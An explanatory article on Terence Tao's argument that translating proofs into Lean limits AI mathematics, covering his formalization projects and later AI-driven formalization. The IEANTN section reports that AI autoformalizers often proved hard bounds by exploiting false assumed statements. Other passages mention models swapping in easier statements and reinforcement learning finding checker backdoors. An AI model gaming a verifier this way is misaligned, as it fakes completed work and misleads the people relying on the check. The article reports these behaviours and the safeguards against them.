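# Terence Tao on autoformalization as the bottleneck for AI mathematics

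## What it means to translate a proof into Lean

Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate mathematics from its usual mixture of English and symbols into a formal language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has argued since 2023 that mathematics done with AI can be trusted and scaled up only if software checks the proofs, and that the slow work of translating them is holding it back. The software is mostly Lean, a programming language and proof checker.

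### What a proof on paper leaves out

A published proof omits whatever its author expects a trained reader to supply, such as a short calculation or a fact so obvious that nobody would count it as a step. Tao (2024), in *Machine assisted proof*, gives the example of combining three sets A, B and C into triples. Pairing A with B first and then adding C gives objects of the form ((x, y), z), while pairing B with C first gives (x, (y, z)). Mathematicians switch between the two forms without comment, but in most formal languages they are different objects, so someone has to prove that they correspond and then transfer each fact from one to the other.

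A theorem in Lean consists of a statement of its hypotheses and conclusion, and a proof, which is code that derives the conclusion from the hypotheses. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms. An author can write the keyword `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean then treats the statement as assumed. The command `#print axioms` lists every unproved assumption a theorem depends on, including any use of `sorry`.

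That command is worth running because parts of Lean outside the kernel can have faults. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, presents a nonsensical proof of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. For one odd input, a function that cuts up strings of text returned the empty string according to Lean's logic and the whole string according to the compiled code. Anything can be proved from such a contradiction. The kernel was sound, but the proof used an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, and `#print axioms` listed it beside the three standard ones. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days of the report.

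Nearly all Lean users build on Mathlib, a shared library of already formalized definitions and theorems, rather than working up from the axioms. In Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, Tao credited such libraries with making formal mathematics practical. He said volunteers had formalized the basic theorems of an undergraduate degree one by one, so new projects could start from there.

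### Three numbers greater than 1

If three numbers are all greater than 1, their sum is at least 3. On paper this needs no proof. In Lean it might look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_at_least_three (a b c : ℝ)
    (ha : 1 < a) (hb : 1 < b) (hc : 1 < c) :
    3 ≤ a + b + c := by
  have hab : 1 + 1 < a + b := add_lt_add ha hb
  have habc : 1 + 1 + 1 < a + b + c := add_lt_add hab hc
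  have three : (1 + 1 + 1 : ℝ) = 3 := by norm_num
  rw [three] at habc
  exact le_of_lt habc
```

The first line loads Mathlib. The next three lines give the statement. In it, a, b and c are real numbers (ℝ), `ha`, `hb` and `hc` are the hypotheses that each number exceeds 1, and the conclusion comes after the last colon. The word `by` opens the proof.

The line that begins `have hab` adds the first two inequalities. It uses `add_lt_add`, a Mathlib lemma stating that if x < y and z < w, then x + z < y + w. The next line adds the third inequality in the same way. The line named `three` uses `norm_num`, a routine for arithmetic with explicit numbers, to prove that 1 + 1 + 1 equals 3. The `rw` line uses that fact to rewrite `habc` as 3 < a + b + c. The last line uses another library lemma, `le_of_lt`, to weaken "less than" to "less than or equal to", which completes the proof.

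The ℝ in the line named `three` is easy to forget. On paper, 3 is a natural number, an integer and a real number. In Lean these are separate objects with different types. Lean can infer that the 3 in the statement is real because a, b and c are real. The line named `three` has no such variables, so without the annotation Lean would take its numbers as natural numbers. That line would still compile, since 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 is also true of natural numbers, but the next line would fail because those natural numbers don't occur in `habc`.

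An experienced user would replace all five lines of proof with `linarith`, a Mathlib routine for linear inequalities, but a beginner would first have to learn that it exists.

The statement of a theorem has to be translated correctly as well as its proof, because Lean rejects an incorrect proof but will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, describes an example from January 2026. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had drafted the formal version of an inequality containing n^(3/2), and Tao had looked it over and approved it. But Lean interpreted 3/2 as division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 1, so the formal statement was about n^1. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, quickly proved it. A human formalizer might have found the lemma suspiciously easy. Tao pointed out that the error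 would have surfaced anyway once someone tried to use the lemma, as long as the final theorem was stated correctly. An error in the final theorem's statement would not surface this way, so someone has to read that statement.

### A ten-page paper on Maclaurin's inequality

Tao came to Lean because he wanted a way to check contributions to large collaborations automatically. Kevin Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, traces this interest to the Polymath Project, which Timothy Gowers started in 2009 and which let anyone help solve a research problem by commenting on a blog. It worked up to a point, but more participants meant more mistakes, and a human moderator had to check every contribution. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*, Tao called this "a huge bottleneck" and said a typical project had about ten authors.

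In October 2023 he set out to learn Lean by formalizing a paper of his own. It was ten pages long and elementary. For n real numbers, let $s_k$ be the average of all the products one can form from k of them. Maclaurin's classical inequality compares these averages when the numbers are positive, and Tao had proved a version that allows negative numbers as well:

$$|s_l|^{1/l} \le C \max\left( (l/k)^{1/2}|s_k|^{1/k},\ (l/(k+1))^{1/2}|s_{k+1}|^{1/(k+1)} \right)$$

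for $1 \le k < l \le n$, with C a constant. He thought the job might take a week.

The steps that had been easy on paper took the most work. According to Hartnett, Tao had to find a library lemma for the fact worked through above, and his code kept failing because he had not specified which kind of 3 he meant. On 17 October, Tao (2023) reported that it was surprisingly hard to prove that a polynomial which is zero everywhere has only zero coefficients. Four days later he had finished a theorem whose proof fills less than a page of the paper but took 200 lines of Lean. Tao (2023) wrote that about 50 of those lines went to showing that log(eᵗ + a) is a convex function of t, a fact stated without proof in the paper because it is a routine calculus exercise.

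By late October, each line of the paper was taking Tao about an hour to formalize. On 27 October, Tao (2023) explained that he had first been slowed by his ignorance of Lean, but now by its tools, which could not simplify expressions full of exponents, so he had to apply the laws of exponents one at a time. He was also stuck for a while on the inequality 2e − 2 ≤ 8(e − 2). A calculator can check it immediately, but a proof needs a guaranteed lower bound on e, which he got from the first three terms of its series, 1 + 1 + 1/2.

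While formalizing the paper, Tao (2023) found a real mistake. An expression with n − k − 1 in its denominator diverges when n = 3 and k = 2. The error was easy to fix because it affects only small values of n, which can be treated separately.

Tao finished in early November, after nearly a month and perhaps a hundred hours of work. In his summing-up he reckoned that formalizing the paper had taken about 20 times as long as writing it (in two later interviews he put the usual factor at about ten). Most of that time went on finding the right lemma, syntax and tactic rather than typing out extra detail, since the Lean files were only about three times the size of the paper's source file. Better tools might cut this searching. He also said that he probably wouldn't do this alone again.

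### Twenty people and a blueprint

On 9 November 2023 Tao, Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners posted a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, or PFR. The theorem concerns sets of binary lists such as (0, 1, 1, 0), which are added entry by entry with the rule 1 + 1 = 0. If A is a random set of such lists, adding its members in pairs gives far more sums than A has members. If there are only K times as many sums as members, A must be close to a subgroup, a set that contains the sum of any two of its members. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘A-Team’ of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets* (2023), the four proved a version in which about K¹² shifted copies of a subgroup no bigger than A can cover A.

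Four days after posting the paper, Tao invited volunteers to help formalize it. In *Welcome!*, Tao (2023) told them that he was already confident the proof was right and mainly wanted to learn how a group could do this sort of work. He predicted that the hardest part would be an appendix of standard facts about Shannon entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in a random quantity. The whole proof relies on entropy, which Mathlib did not contain.

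The group organized itself around a blueprint, a very detailed informal version of the proof, cut into small lemmas that each name the earlier ones they depend on. Software by the mathematician Patrick Massot draws the lemmas as a chart of bubbles, and a bubble turns green once someone has proved that lemma in Lean. Yaël Dillies, then a PhD student, had a rough version of the blueprint up within a day. Tao cut the argument into lemmas with proofs of about five lines, where an ordinary paper might have proofs of 20. Once the lemmas were stated in Lean, with `sorry` in place of their proofs, people could work in any order and use lemmas that nobody had proved yet. Tao (2023) called this effect "decoupling". A contributor could prove one lemma without understanding the whole argument, and someone who understood the argument could work on the blueprint without knowing much Lean.

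Most of the first week was spent formalizing basic probability theory that Mathlib lacked, especially entropy. Even this required decisions that the paper doesn't discuss. The proof needs entropy only for random variables with finitely many outcomes on finite probability spaces, which would have been the quickest case to formalize, but a more general definition would be more useful to Mathlib afterwards. Facts that papers leave unstated, such as that the joint entropy of X and Y equals that of Y and X, needed their own lemmas.

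On 22 November Tao posted a list of 22 outstanding lemmas, and people claimed them by replying. Six days later he had more volunteers than tasks, and when he added one more small task, someone finished it in 46 minutes. On 5 December Lean accepted the main theorem with no `sorry` left. Formalizing the 33-page paper had taken more than 20 people about three weeks. Tao did not have to check their proofs line by line, a task that had been the main difficulty with Polymath.

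Tao (2023) estimated in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* that he had written about 5 percent of the code; he had spent most of his time on the blueprint and on coordinating people. As with the Maclaurin paper, the mathematically interesting parts were fairly easy to formalize and the "obvious" ones took longer, in this case some properties of independent random variables near the end. Rémy Degenne, another participant, said in the same discussion that he had contributed more than 5,000 lines, all about entropy and none related to the main part of the paper. Much of the work, then, went into material that Mathlib lacked rather than into the new proof, and the next project on entropy could in principle reuse that material (though Mathlib itself still has no Shannon entropy).

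### From 12 to 11

Not long afterwards, Jyun-Jie Liao found a way to lower the exponent in the theorem from 12 to 11. Revising a paper for a change like that means rereading every line, because any of them might depend on the old number. Tao told Lex Fridman that in Lean, the group changed the 12 to an 11 in the main theorem and ran the compiler. About 90 percent of the lines still worked, and Lean marked the rest in red. Repairing those broke a few more, but within a day or two the group had fixed them all and had a checked proof of the stronger theorem.

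The next improvement, from 11 to 9, needed more new material, and Sébastien Gouëzel completed it in November 2024 by copying lemmas from the earlier version and fixing them wherever Lean raised an error. According to the discussion in Tao (2024), *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 3.0*, Gouëzel also ran the command that lists axioms and found that every main theorem in the project now depended on a `sorry`, accidentally introduced when Dillies reorganized some of the code. Once Gouëzel had tracked it down, it was easy to fill.

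### The part a machine would take over

Massot thought the speed of the PFR project was weak evidence about formalization in general. In the discussion that followed, he noted that at least 2,000 mathematics papers had appeared during those three weeks and that Tao's group had formalized one. He added that someone as famous as Tao can find 15 helpers at once, but other people can't. It also helped that PFR was largely self-contained. Another well-known Lean project, on a theorem of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze, took about eighteen months to formalize a ten-page proof because the proof relied on so much other theory.

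Autoformalization would replace the helpers with software. Tao had come to think of the blueprint as a programming language that people, for now, compile by hand. The day after the project ended, he suggested that language models could translate English into a blueprint and a blueprint into Lean, and that each step was much more feasible than translating English directly into Lean. Filling in a `sorry` is the natural place to start, since Lean rejects every failed attempt and the model can try again. Choosing the definitions and stating the lemmas is harder to automate, because a wrong statement can still compile. Software has since made substantial progress on both tasks. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 its model Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, largely on its own.

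## Tao's argument and his forecasts

### Proofs that look right

Tao wants software to do the translating because AI-written proofs are hard to check by eye. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2025, he said that a bad proof by an untrained person is usually easy to recognize from its basic mistakes. A language model's proof can look flawless even when it is wrong, because the model was trained to produce text that resembles correct text. The error may also be one that no human would make. By March 2026 Tao was using AI regularly in his own research, but OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) reports that he still worried about polished arguments with a hidden weak step.

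Small error rates also add up. Tao's example was a proof of 20 steps in which a model goes wrong 10 percent of the time at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12,$$

or about one in eight. A better model soon meets the same problem in longer proofs: with a failure rate of 1 percent and 200 steps, the chance is about 13 percent. Checking each step as it is made changes the sum. A model that learns at once that a step has failed, and can try again, needs 1/0.9 attempts per step on average, so 20 steps take about 22 attempts. This is a little too kind to Lean, because Tao was talking about steps in the wrong direction. Lean rejects an invalid step, but it accepts a valid one that leads nowhere, and Tao thought that AI struggled to notice when it had taken a wrong turn.

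AI mathematics needs more checking than people can do. In *Machine assisted proof*, Tao wrote that mathematical collaborations rarely have more than about five authors, partly because each has to trust and verify the work of all the others. Five authors make 20 pairs of checker and checked, and fifty would make 2,450. In March 2026 Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Terence Tao*, that generating ideas with AI now took almost no effort and that AI-generated submissions were flooding journals. Training AI also requires checking. A computer can mark a numerical answer, but an informal proof needs a human grader, and nobody can hire enough graders for billions of training runs.

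Lean checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. Tao told Scientific American that the finished PFR project took about half an hour to compile. He calls working with strangers in this way "trustless mathematics", and it would work equally well with an unreliable machine. He also expected Lean to filter out what AI models made up, and the models to take over the tedious parts of formalization.

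Lean can check a proof only after someone has translated it into Lean. If translation is slow, most AI-written proofs will go unchecked or wait for a human reader, however fast models produce them. Tao wrote in 2024 that formalization had to become more efficient before very large collaborations could become common in mathematics.

### What the check covers

All of this relies on the check being sound. Thomas Hales and 21 others spent eleven years formalizing his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. His guest post on Tao's blog, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), discusses whether Lean is reliable. A successful check rules out missing cases and sign errors. But as Lee (2026) explains in *(auto)formalization, but why*, it establishes only the formal statement, relative to the axioms and assumptions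 used.

Lean is based on type theory, rather than the set theory most mathematicians learned. Type theory gives every object a type and treats paradoxical constructions, such as the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, as syntax errors. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that showed how to translate set theory into this kind of type theory, and a version of the type theory back into set theory. The second translation needs extra axioms about very large infinite sets, so a mathematician who accepts those axioms has little reason to worry about Lean's logic. A reader still has to check for axioms that someone has added to a particular proof.

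The checker's own code could also be wrong. Lean's developers keep the kernel small for this reason, and users can run other checkers on the same proof. Tao told Patel that proof assistants must have no backdoors, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing the check, is so good at finding them. Leo de Moura, who developed Lean, gives the same warning in his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, which present a tool called Comparator. Someone writes a file of statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and Comparator checks a submitted solution against it, so a model that swaps in an easier statement should fail.

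Comparator can't check whether the original statement was the intended one. Tao acknowledged in 2024 that a formal definition might differ subtly from the human version. He thought this unlikely, "especially if the formal proof tracks the human written proof closely". Human formalizers generally followed a written proof, but an AI system may not.

In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. The first is finding any Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem, using a written proof as a guide. The second is translating a whole text faithfully, including its definitions and arguments. An AI system can succeed at the first task by changing the argument, so its success doesn't show that the written proof was right. Their main example is OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the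 Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can blow up. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

A reader who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean proof even if the written proof has a hole in it, provided that the formal statement is right. But the Lean proof doesn't assure a reader who wants to learn the argument from the paper that the written version is sound. Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). This limits any method meant to work for every possible text, but it doesn't show how often a model mistranslates an ordinary paper.

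### Twenty-two million questions

The PFR volunteers had formalized a proof that already existed. In September 2024 Tao started a project to see whether a crowd could work the same way on questions nobody had answered. The project concerned operations that combine two elements of a set to give a third, as addition does. Such an operation, written ◇, may obey the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, the associative law, (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z), or many stranger ones.

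Some laws imply others. For example, if x ◇ y = z ◇ w for all x, y, z and w, then every combination gives the same result, so the commutative law holds. But the commutative law does not imply the associative law. Averaging is commutative, because the order of two numbers does not affect their average, but it is not associative. Averaging 0 with 0 and the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

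In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) took the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times and asked whether each one implies each of the others, a total of 22,028,942 questions. More than fifty contributors, including Tao, had answered them all by 14 April 2025. According to Hartnett, the volunteers settled over 99 percent within days, but 238 questions remained after a month and four were still open at the end of March. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

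Computers did most of the work, but very little of it involved modern AI. Brute-force searches through small multiplication tables produced a large share of the counterexamples. To prove the true implications, the group relied on automated theorem provers, an older kind of program that searches for proofs by applying fixed logical rules. Because law A implies law C whenever A implies B and B implies C, only 10,657 of the 8,178,279 true implications needed a direct proof. The paper's summary of its main techniques does not include language models, and Tao told Fridman, "We were hoping to use a lot of AI as well."

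The project is good evidence that strangers can do research together when Lean checks their work. It is weaker evidence about translating mathematics into Lean, because it avoided most of the difficulty. Algebraic laws are already almost formal, and contributors wrote programs to convert the provers' output into Lean. Ordinary papers can't be translated this way. Lean checked only the 10,657 direct proofs and 586,925 refutations, because compiling 22 million separate theorems would have taken too long. Other programs worked out the remaining answers from those results.

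The mathematician John Baez, an expert on cohomology, said, "This seems like a colossal waste of time to me," though he added that he felt the same way about college football. Hartnett describes an exchange that might count as Tao's reply. The volunteers had come across a construction they called magma cohomology, which extends a well-studied theory of when groups can be enlarged. Tao asked Baez whether anyone had seen it before, and Baez said he had never encountered it. So the project did find something new, though that doesn't settle whether the find was worth the effort. Tao wanted to try out a method and had never promised a great discovery.

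### Project managers

Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects more broadly to what *Machine assisted proof* leaves out. In Silicon Reckoner's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, he concedes that Tao makes "a pretty good case". But he argues that Tao writes of what will be possible "as technology advances" as though nobody were directing it, when the technology industry is developing AI in pursuit of enormous returns. The article also leaves out the energy that AI consumes, he says. Harris would require grant proposals to mechanize mathematics to carry energy ratings like those on new appliances.

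Harris also objects to Tao's phrase "project managers" for the people who would divide a large proof into pieces. He thinks the vocabulary brings corporate values with it, and asks why Tao didn't choose "orchestra conductor" or "team leader". Tao hopes that dividing the work will let people without advanced training contribute to research. Harris responds with the example of Gaspard de Prony, who organized the mass calculation of logarithm tables and marvelled that his least intelligent workers made the fewest errors. On that precedent, breaking mathematics into small tasks could produce more drudgery than participation.

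Harris criticizes Tao's assumption that easy formalization would be good for mathematics, because the companies selling the models have aims of their own. He doesn't dispute that Lean can check a proof. Tao had already granted part of this criticism in a lecture in London in July 2024, when he said that academics couldn't compete with industry's resources and suggested public funding for models light enough to run in a laboratory. By September 2026 he had moved closer to Harris's position, though not in reply to him. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration that he and 24 other Fields medalists had signed. It states that the companies' push to use mathematical problems as benchmarks is harming the subject, and that their goals and those of mathematicians are "severely misaligned".

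### A paper that takes ten days to write

Tao measures the difficulty of translation by the de Bruijn factor, which is the time needed to formalize a proof divided by the time needed to write it up in the ordinary way. In interviews in 2024 and June 2025 he put it at about 10. The table shows how long formalization would take at various ratios for a paper that takes ten days to write.

| Cost ratio | Time to formalize | Paper and formal proof together |
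|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 days | 110 days |
| 2 | 20 days | 30 days |
| 1 | 10 days | 20 days |
| 0.5 | 5 days | 15 days, or less if software drafts the paper from the formal proof |

At a ratio of 10, few people would formalize a paper without a special reason. In 2024, Tao advised doing it if it would teach you Lean or if other people really cared whether the result was correct, and otherwise waiting for the ratio to fall to about 2. An extra 20 days might be worth spending on a long or disputed proof. Below a ratio of 1, the formal version is quicker to produce, so it makes sense to write it first.

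This is why Tao expects a sudden change. A fall in the ratio from nine to eight to seven is "no big deal", he told Fridman, because formalizing is still an extra job. Once the ratio drops below 1, he expects mathematicians to switch to formalizing, as they did to LaTeX, the typesetting language nearly all of them use. They adopted LaTeX within a few years once it became easier than its competitors.

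The comparison with LaTeX is imperfect because a Lean file doesn't replace a readable paper, whereas LaTeX did the same job as the typewriters and word processors before it. Authors will save time by starting in Lean only if software can also write most of the paper. Some might switch before the ratio reaches 1 if journals offered faster refereeing for formalized papers, as Tao suggested they could. The referee would comment on a result's significance and leave its correctness to Lean. Twenty extra days of work would be worthwhile if they saved six months of waiting.

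The ratio is already far below 1 for some authors. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports that he and his collaborators formalized a 145-page paper of his in about 36 hours.

Tao's account of the bottleneck changed over the same period. In 2024 he said that it was usability, or "getting the humans to use it", rather than computing power. In June 2025 he named the search for lemmas in Mathlib. He also said that GitHub Copilot's suggestions were exactly right about a quarter of the time and rubbish about half the time. Both were obstacles for people writing Lean by hand. In March 2026 he told Patel that the bottleneck was now verifying and evaluating ideas, but he was talking about science in general. Lean can help with part of that work, because it can establish that a theorem is true, but it can't establish that the theorem advances its subject.

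### The forecasts and their dates

Tao first predicted something like autoformalization in November 2014, on a panel of prizewinning mathematicians. He said that researchers might one day write papers in a language that software would convert into formal code, and that they would get an error message wherever the computer couldn't follow a step. Hartnett writes that the other panelists reacted with disbelief. Tao's later forecasts are more specific about what AI would do, but only some include a date.

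| Made | Forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Software converts papers into formal code (Hartnett) | "One day" |
| 2023 | AI is a trustworthy co-author, if used correctly (Patel) | By 2026 |
| 2024 | AI is a useful co-pilot that can fill in a step the author believes but can't prove (Scientific American) | In three years |
| 2024 | An author explains a proof to an AI, which formalizes it and returns both a paper and a Lean proof (Scientific American) | "In the future" |
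| 2024 | The cost ratio falls below 1 (Tao) | No date, but "no fundamental obstacle" |
| 2025 | The cost ratio falls below 1, and journals may referee formalized papers faster (Lex Fridman Podcast) | "One day" |
| 2026 | AI can do much of what mathematics students now spend their time on (Patel) | Within a decade |

Tao's dated forecasts are about AI helping with mathematics in general. He set no date for when translating ordinary language into formal language would take little effort, and in June 2025 he still called this step "extremely hard". He explained that a reader can understand a sentence with a few grammatical mistakes, but one small mistake can turn formal code into nonsense.

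Tao was also cautious about AI's abilities. When the Scientific American interviewer mentioned two AI researchers who expected machines to surpass every human at finding proofs within two or three years, he called their timetable "maybe a little bit aggressive". His own co-pilot forecast turned out to be too slow, judging by his later account. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he said that AI "really started being useful" in 2025.

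Another researcher, Josef Urban, described in January 2026 how AI had formalized large parts of a topology textbook, producing 130,000 lines in two weeks. Hales quotes Urban's prediction that autoformalization "may become quite easy and ubiquitous in 2026".

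## How far automatic translation gets

An autoformalizer is a language model, or a team of them, that can run Lean. It does much the same work as the PFR volunteers. It reads a paper or blueprint, drafts the statements in Lean with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and then fills in the proofs one at a time.

It relies on Lean's error messages to fill them in. Suppose a model wrote the proof about three numbers greater than 1 but left out the ℝ. Lean would report that the `rw` line couldn't find the expression to rewrite. The model would read the message, try a correction and compile again. It could repeat this hundreds of times without human supervision.

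Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, explained in October 2026 how he organizes this for a whole theorem. He starts with several papers or books that prove it, if they exist, because some proofs are easier to formalize than others. One AI agent picks the most convenient proof, a second audits the choice and a third writes a blueprint. An orchestrating agent then directs up to twelve others and builds a dependency graph, like the chart of bubbles in the PFR project. The agents write the main theorems and key lemmas in Lean early and freeze them, so that an agent stuck on a lemma can't replace it with an easier one.

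Armstrong uses a cheap model, GPT 6 Luna, to write much of his Lean code, and stronger models to fix its mistakes. He says Luna gets about 80 percent of its work right.

### Gauss and the prime number theorem

Tools in mid-2025 were far less capable. GitHub Copilot suggested a few lines of code rather than a whole proof, and Tao found its suggestions exactly right about a quarter of the time.

In September 2025 the start-up Math Inc. announced that its agent, Gauss, had formalized the strong prime number theorem. Tao and the mathematician Alex Kontorovich had set this goal in January 2024, and their volunteers had completed only part of it after 18 months. Gauss took three weeks and wrote about 25,000 lines of Lean. Mathematicians gave it an informal outline of the proof and expert guidance as it worked. Its task was therefore closer to the second of the two steps Tao had proposed in 2023,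 translating a blueprint into Lean, than to formalizing a paper without such help.

The theorem says how evenly the primes are spread. Let θ(x) be the sum of the natural logarithms of all primes up to x, so that θ(10) = log 2 + log 3 + log 5 + log 7. The strong form states that

$$\theta(x) = x + O\left(x\, e^{-c\sqrt{\log x}}\right)$$

for some c > 0. The O means that the error is at most some constant times the expression in brackets. Textbooks rarely work out the constants because doing so is tedious. Tao's next project was about exactly those constants.

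### A living spreadsheet

Tao launched the Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory Network (IEANTN) in 2025. In his slides for a May 2026 talk, *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, Tao (2026) gives an example of why the constants matter. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott's 2013 proof for every odd number greater than 5 required knowing where "sufficiently large" begins, so that a computer could check the smaller numbers.

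Explicit results often come as long tables. One entry, from a 2022 paper by Fiori, Kadiri and Swidinsky, is

$$|\theta(x) - x| \le 5.9651 \times 10^{-7}\, x \quad \text{for } x \ge e^{30}.$$

In other words, above about 10.7 trillion, θ(x) differs from x by less than 0.00006 percent.

These results depend on one another in a chain that begins with the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control the primes. A 2015 result by Mossinghoff and Trudgian gives a region that contains no zeros, and its size depends on a constant R = 5.5666305. The next link concerns ψ(x), which resembles θ(x) but counts log p again for every power of p up to x. Using R, Fiori, Kadiri and Swidinsky showed that

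$$\frac{|\psi(x) - x|}{x} \le 121.096 \left(\frac{\log x}{R}\right)^{3/2} e^{-2\sqrt{\log x / R}}$$

for all x ≥ 2. Powers of primes are rare, so ψ and θ are close, and the same bound holds for θ with 121.0961 in place of 121.096. Other authors then use the bounds on θ in applications.

One application answers a question from MathOverflow, a website for research mathematicians, about when the least common multiple of 1, 2, …, n is highly abundant. A number is highly abundant if its divisors add up to more than those of any smaller number. The least common multiple has this property exactly when n is at most 70, or from 81 to 96, 125 to 148, or 169 to 172. Estimates for primes rule out every n from 896,932 upwards, and a computer checks the smaller values. Lean has checked the whole argument except one published estimate, which it assumes.

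Improving R can improve every later number in the chain, but authors now have to redo each paper by hand. Tao wants a "living spreadsheet" in which a change to one constant updates all the others within hours or days rather than years. The first phase of IEANTN is to formalize the papers in a single Lean repository. In the second, AI would adapt the proofs whenever an input changes.

The field suits AI for several reasons. A wrong digit can spread from paper to paper, so checking is valuable, and most of the checking is routine arithmetic. *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network*, the project page at IPAM, the Los Angeles institute that runs the project, argues that mathematicians learn little from doing such calculations themselves. Tao adds that most of the intermediate results aren't needed in Mathlib and that the work is unlikely to compete with human-led projects. He therefore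 felt free to use more AI than he would otherwise advise.

By May 2026, dozens of contributors had formalized Chebyshev's bounds on the number of primes, an inequality of Ramanujan's for sufficiently large x, and a conjecture of Erdős about factorizing n!, among other results. The beginning of the chain was much less complete. Zero-free regions were still a future goal, and work was under way on the general route from the zeta function to ψ and on two routes from ψ to θ. For many results, the repository held only a statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof.

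The second phase had also begun. Three of Tao's students were building AI pipelines that take existing bounds on ψ and modify proofs in the repository to get bounds on θ. The pipelines need several hours of computation and may miss the best possible bound, but they work well when the inputs change only slightly.

Formalizing the papers turned up a few errors, most of them minor. Some required consulting the original authors, and some published bounds had to be weakened slightly. A more common problem was that authors had computed their tables with ordinary rounded computer arithmetic, which often left the last digit wrong. That hardly matters to a human reader, but Lean can't prove a bound that is false in its last digit.

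The project now attaches a safety margin to each table. A margin of 1.01, for example, would raise the constant 5.9651 above to about 6.0248. Margins grow slowly along the chain, so a later table might have 1.02. If an earlier margin has to rise a little to cover a rounding error, the later result usually still holds because its own margin is larger. The bounds get slightly worse, but nobody has to redo the whole chain.

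### Proving anything from a false table

The project entered published results without proof, which caused a more serious problem. If a volunteer or an AI system mistranslates such a result, the statement in Lean may be false, but Lean will still accept it as true. For example, someone might take the fact that the logarithm of x is at least 1 whenever x ≥ 3 and enter it with the condition x > 0 instead.

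```lean
import Mathlib

theorem from_the_literature (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) :
    1 ≤ Real.log x := by
  sorry

theorem anything (P : Prop) : P := by
  have h := from_the_literature 1 (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h
```

The second theorem states that every proposition P is true. Its proof applies the faulty statement to x = 1, which gives 1 ≤ log 1. Since log 1 is 0, `norm_num` reduces this to 1 ≤ 0, a contradiction, from which any P follows. An AI system trying to prove a hard estimate could do the same without working on the intended mathematics.

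According to Tao, the autoformalizers often did this. The command that lists axioms doesn't help much, because a legitimate result also depends on `sorry` if it relies on a theorem from the literature that hasn't been formally proved. Human reviewers usually noticed at once that a proof was suspiciously short and easy. In a few cases they noticed only later, when other difficult results also turned out to be mysteriously easy.

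The same tools were good at finding false statements when a simple counterexample existed, such as x = 1 here. The project ran them over the entire repository to look for more, with reasonable success, though the searches were far from comprehensive. Presumably, it would be much harder to catch a bound that fails only for some enormous x, or a mistranslation that happens to be true, like the n^(3/2) that became n^1, since it produces no contradiction.

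### From weeks to hours

On 21 June 2026 Tao posted that, over the past few weeks, AI had been finishing within hours almost every formalization task he set for IEANTN. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, an article that paraphrases the post, adds that volunteers had previously taken weeks to claim and complete such tasks. Those weeks included time spent waiting for a suitable volunteer, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in working speed, although the wait still delays a project. The tasks also suited AI well because the answers were already known and Tao had specified what he wanted.

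Math Inc., the company behind Gauss, sponsors IEANTN, so evidence from elsewhere is useful. Armstrong and collaborators formalized the following results in two to three weeks that autumn.

| Result | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on the Navier–Stokes equations, and existence of weak solutions | About 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Two further theorems on when Navier–Stokes solutions stay smooth | About 48 hours | 208,000 |
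| Armstrong and Vicol's 145-page paper on anomalous diffusion | About 36 hours | 270,000 |
| Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol's paper on a class of Navier–Stokes solutions | One to two days | 87,000 |
| Armstrong, Kuusi and Loher's paper on high-contrast materials | Not given | 381,000 |

The fourth paper shows a limit to how far anyone could strengthen OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026. The paper appeared that same month, so Lean had checked it within weeks. In 2023, Tao needed nearly a month to formalize ten pages of elementary mathematics.

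Armstrong recommends a $200 subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, ideally both. He has several and runs the agents on a server with many processors, since a dozen copies of Lean compiling at once can overwhelm a smaller machine. He can start a job, close his laptop and leave. He doesn't say how many hours of his own attention each project took, so we can't calculate Tao's ratio in human time.

Armstrong is an expert in the mathematics he formalized, and he had spent months learning to manage such projects, so his speed may not be typical. But he has published his instructions for the agents, and other mathematicians are doing similar work. Taylor's (2026) post, *Lean for the working mathematician*, lists steps for anyone with a subscription to a leading model who wants to verify their own papers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who published the post on his blog, wrote that he probably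 wouldn't have believed it in 2024.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

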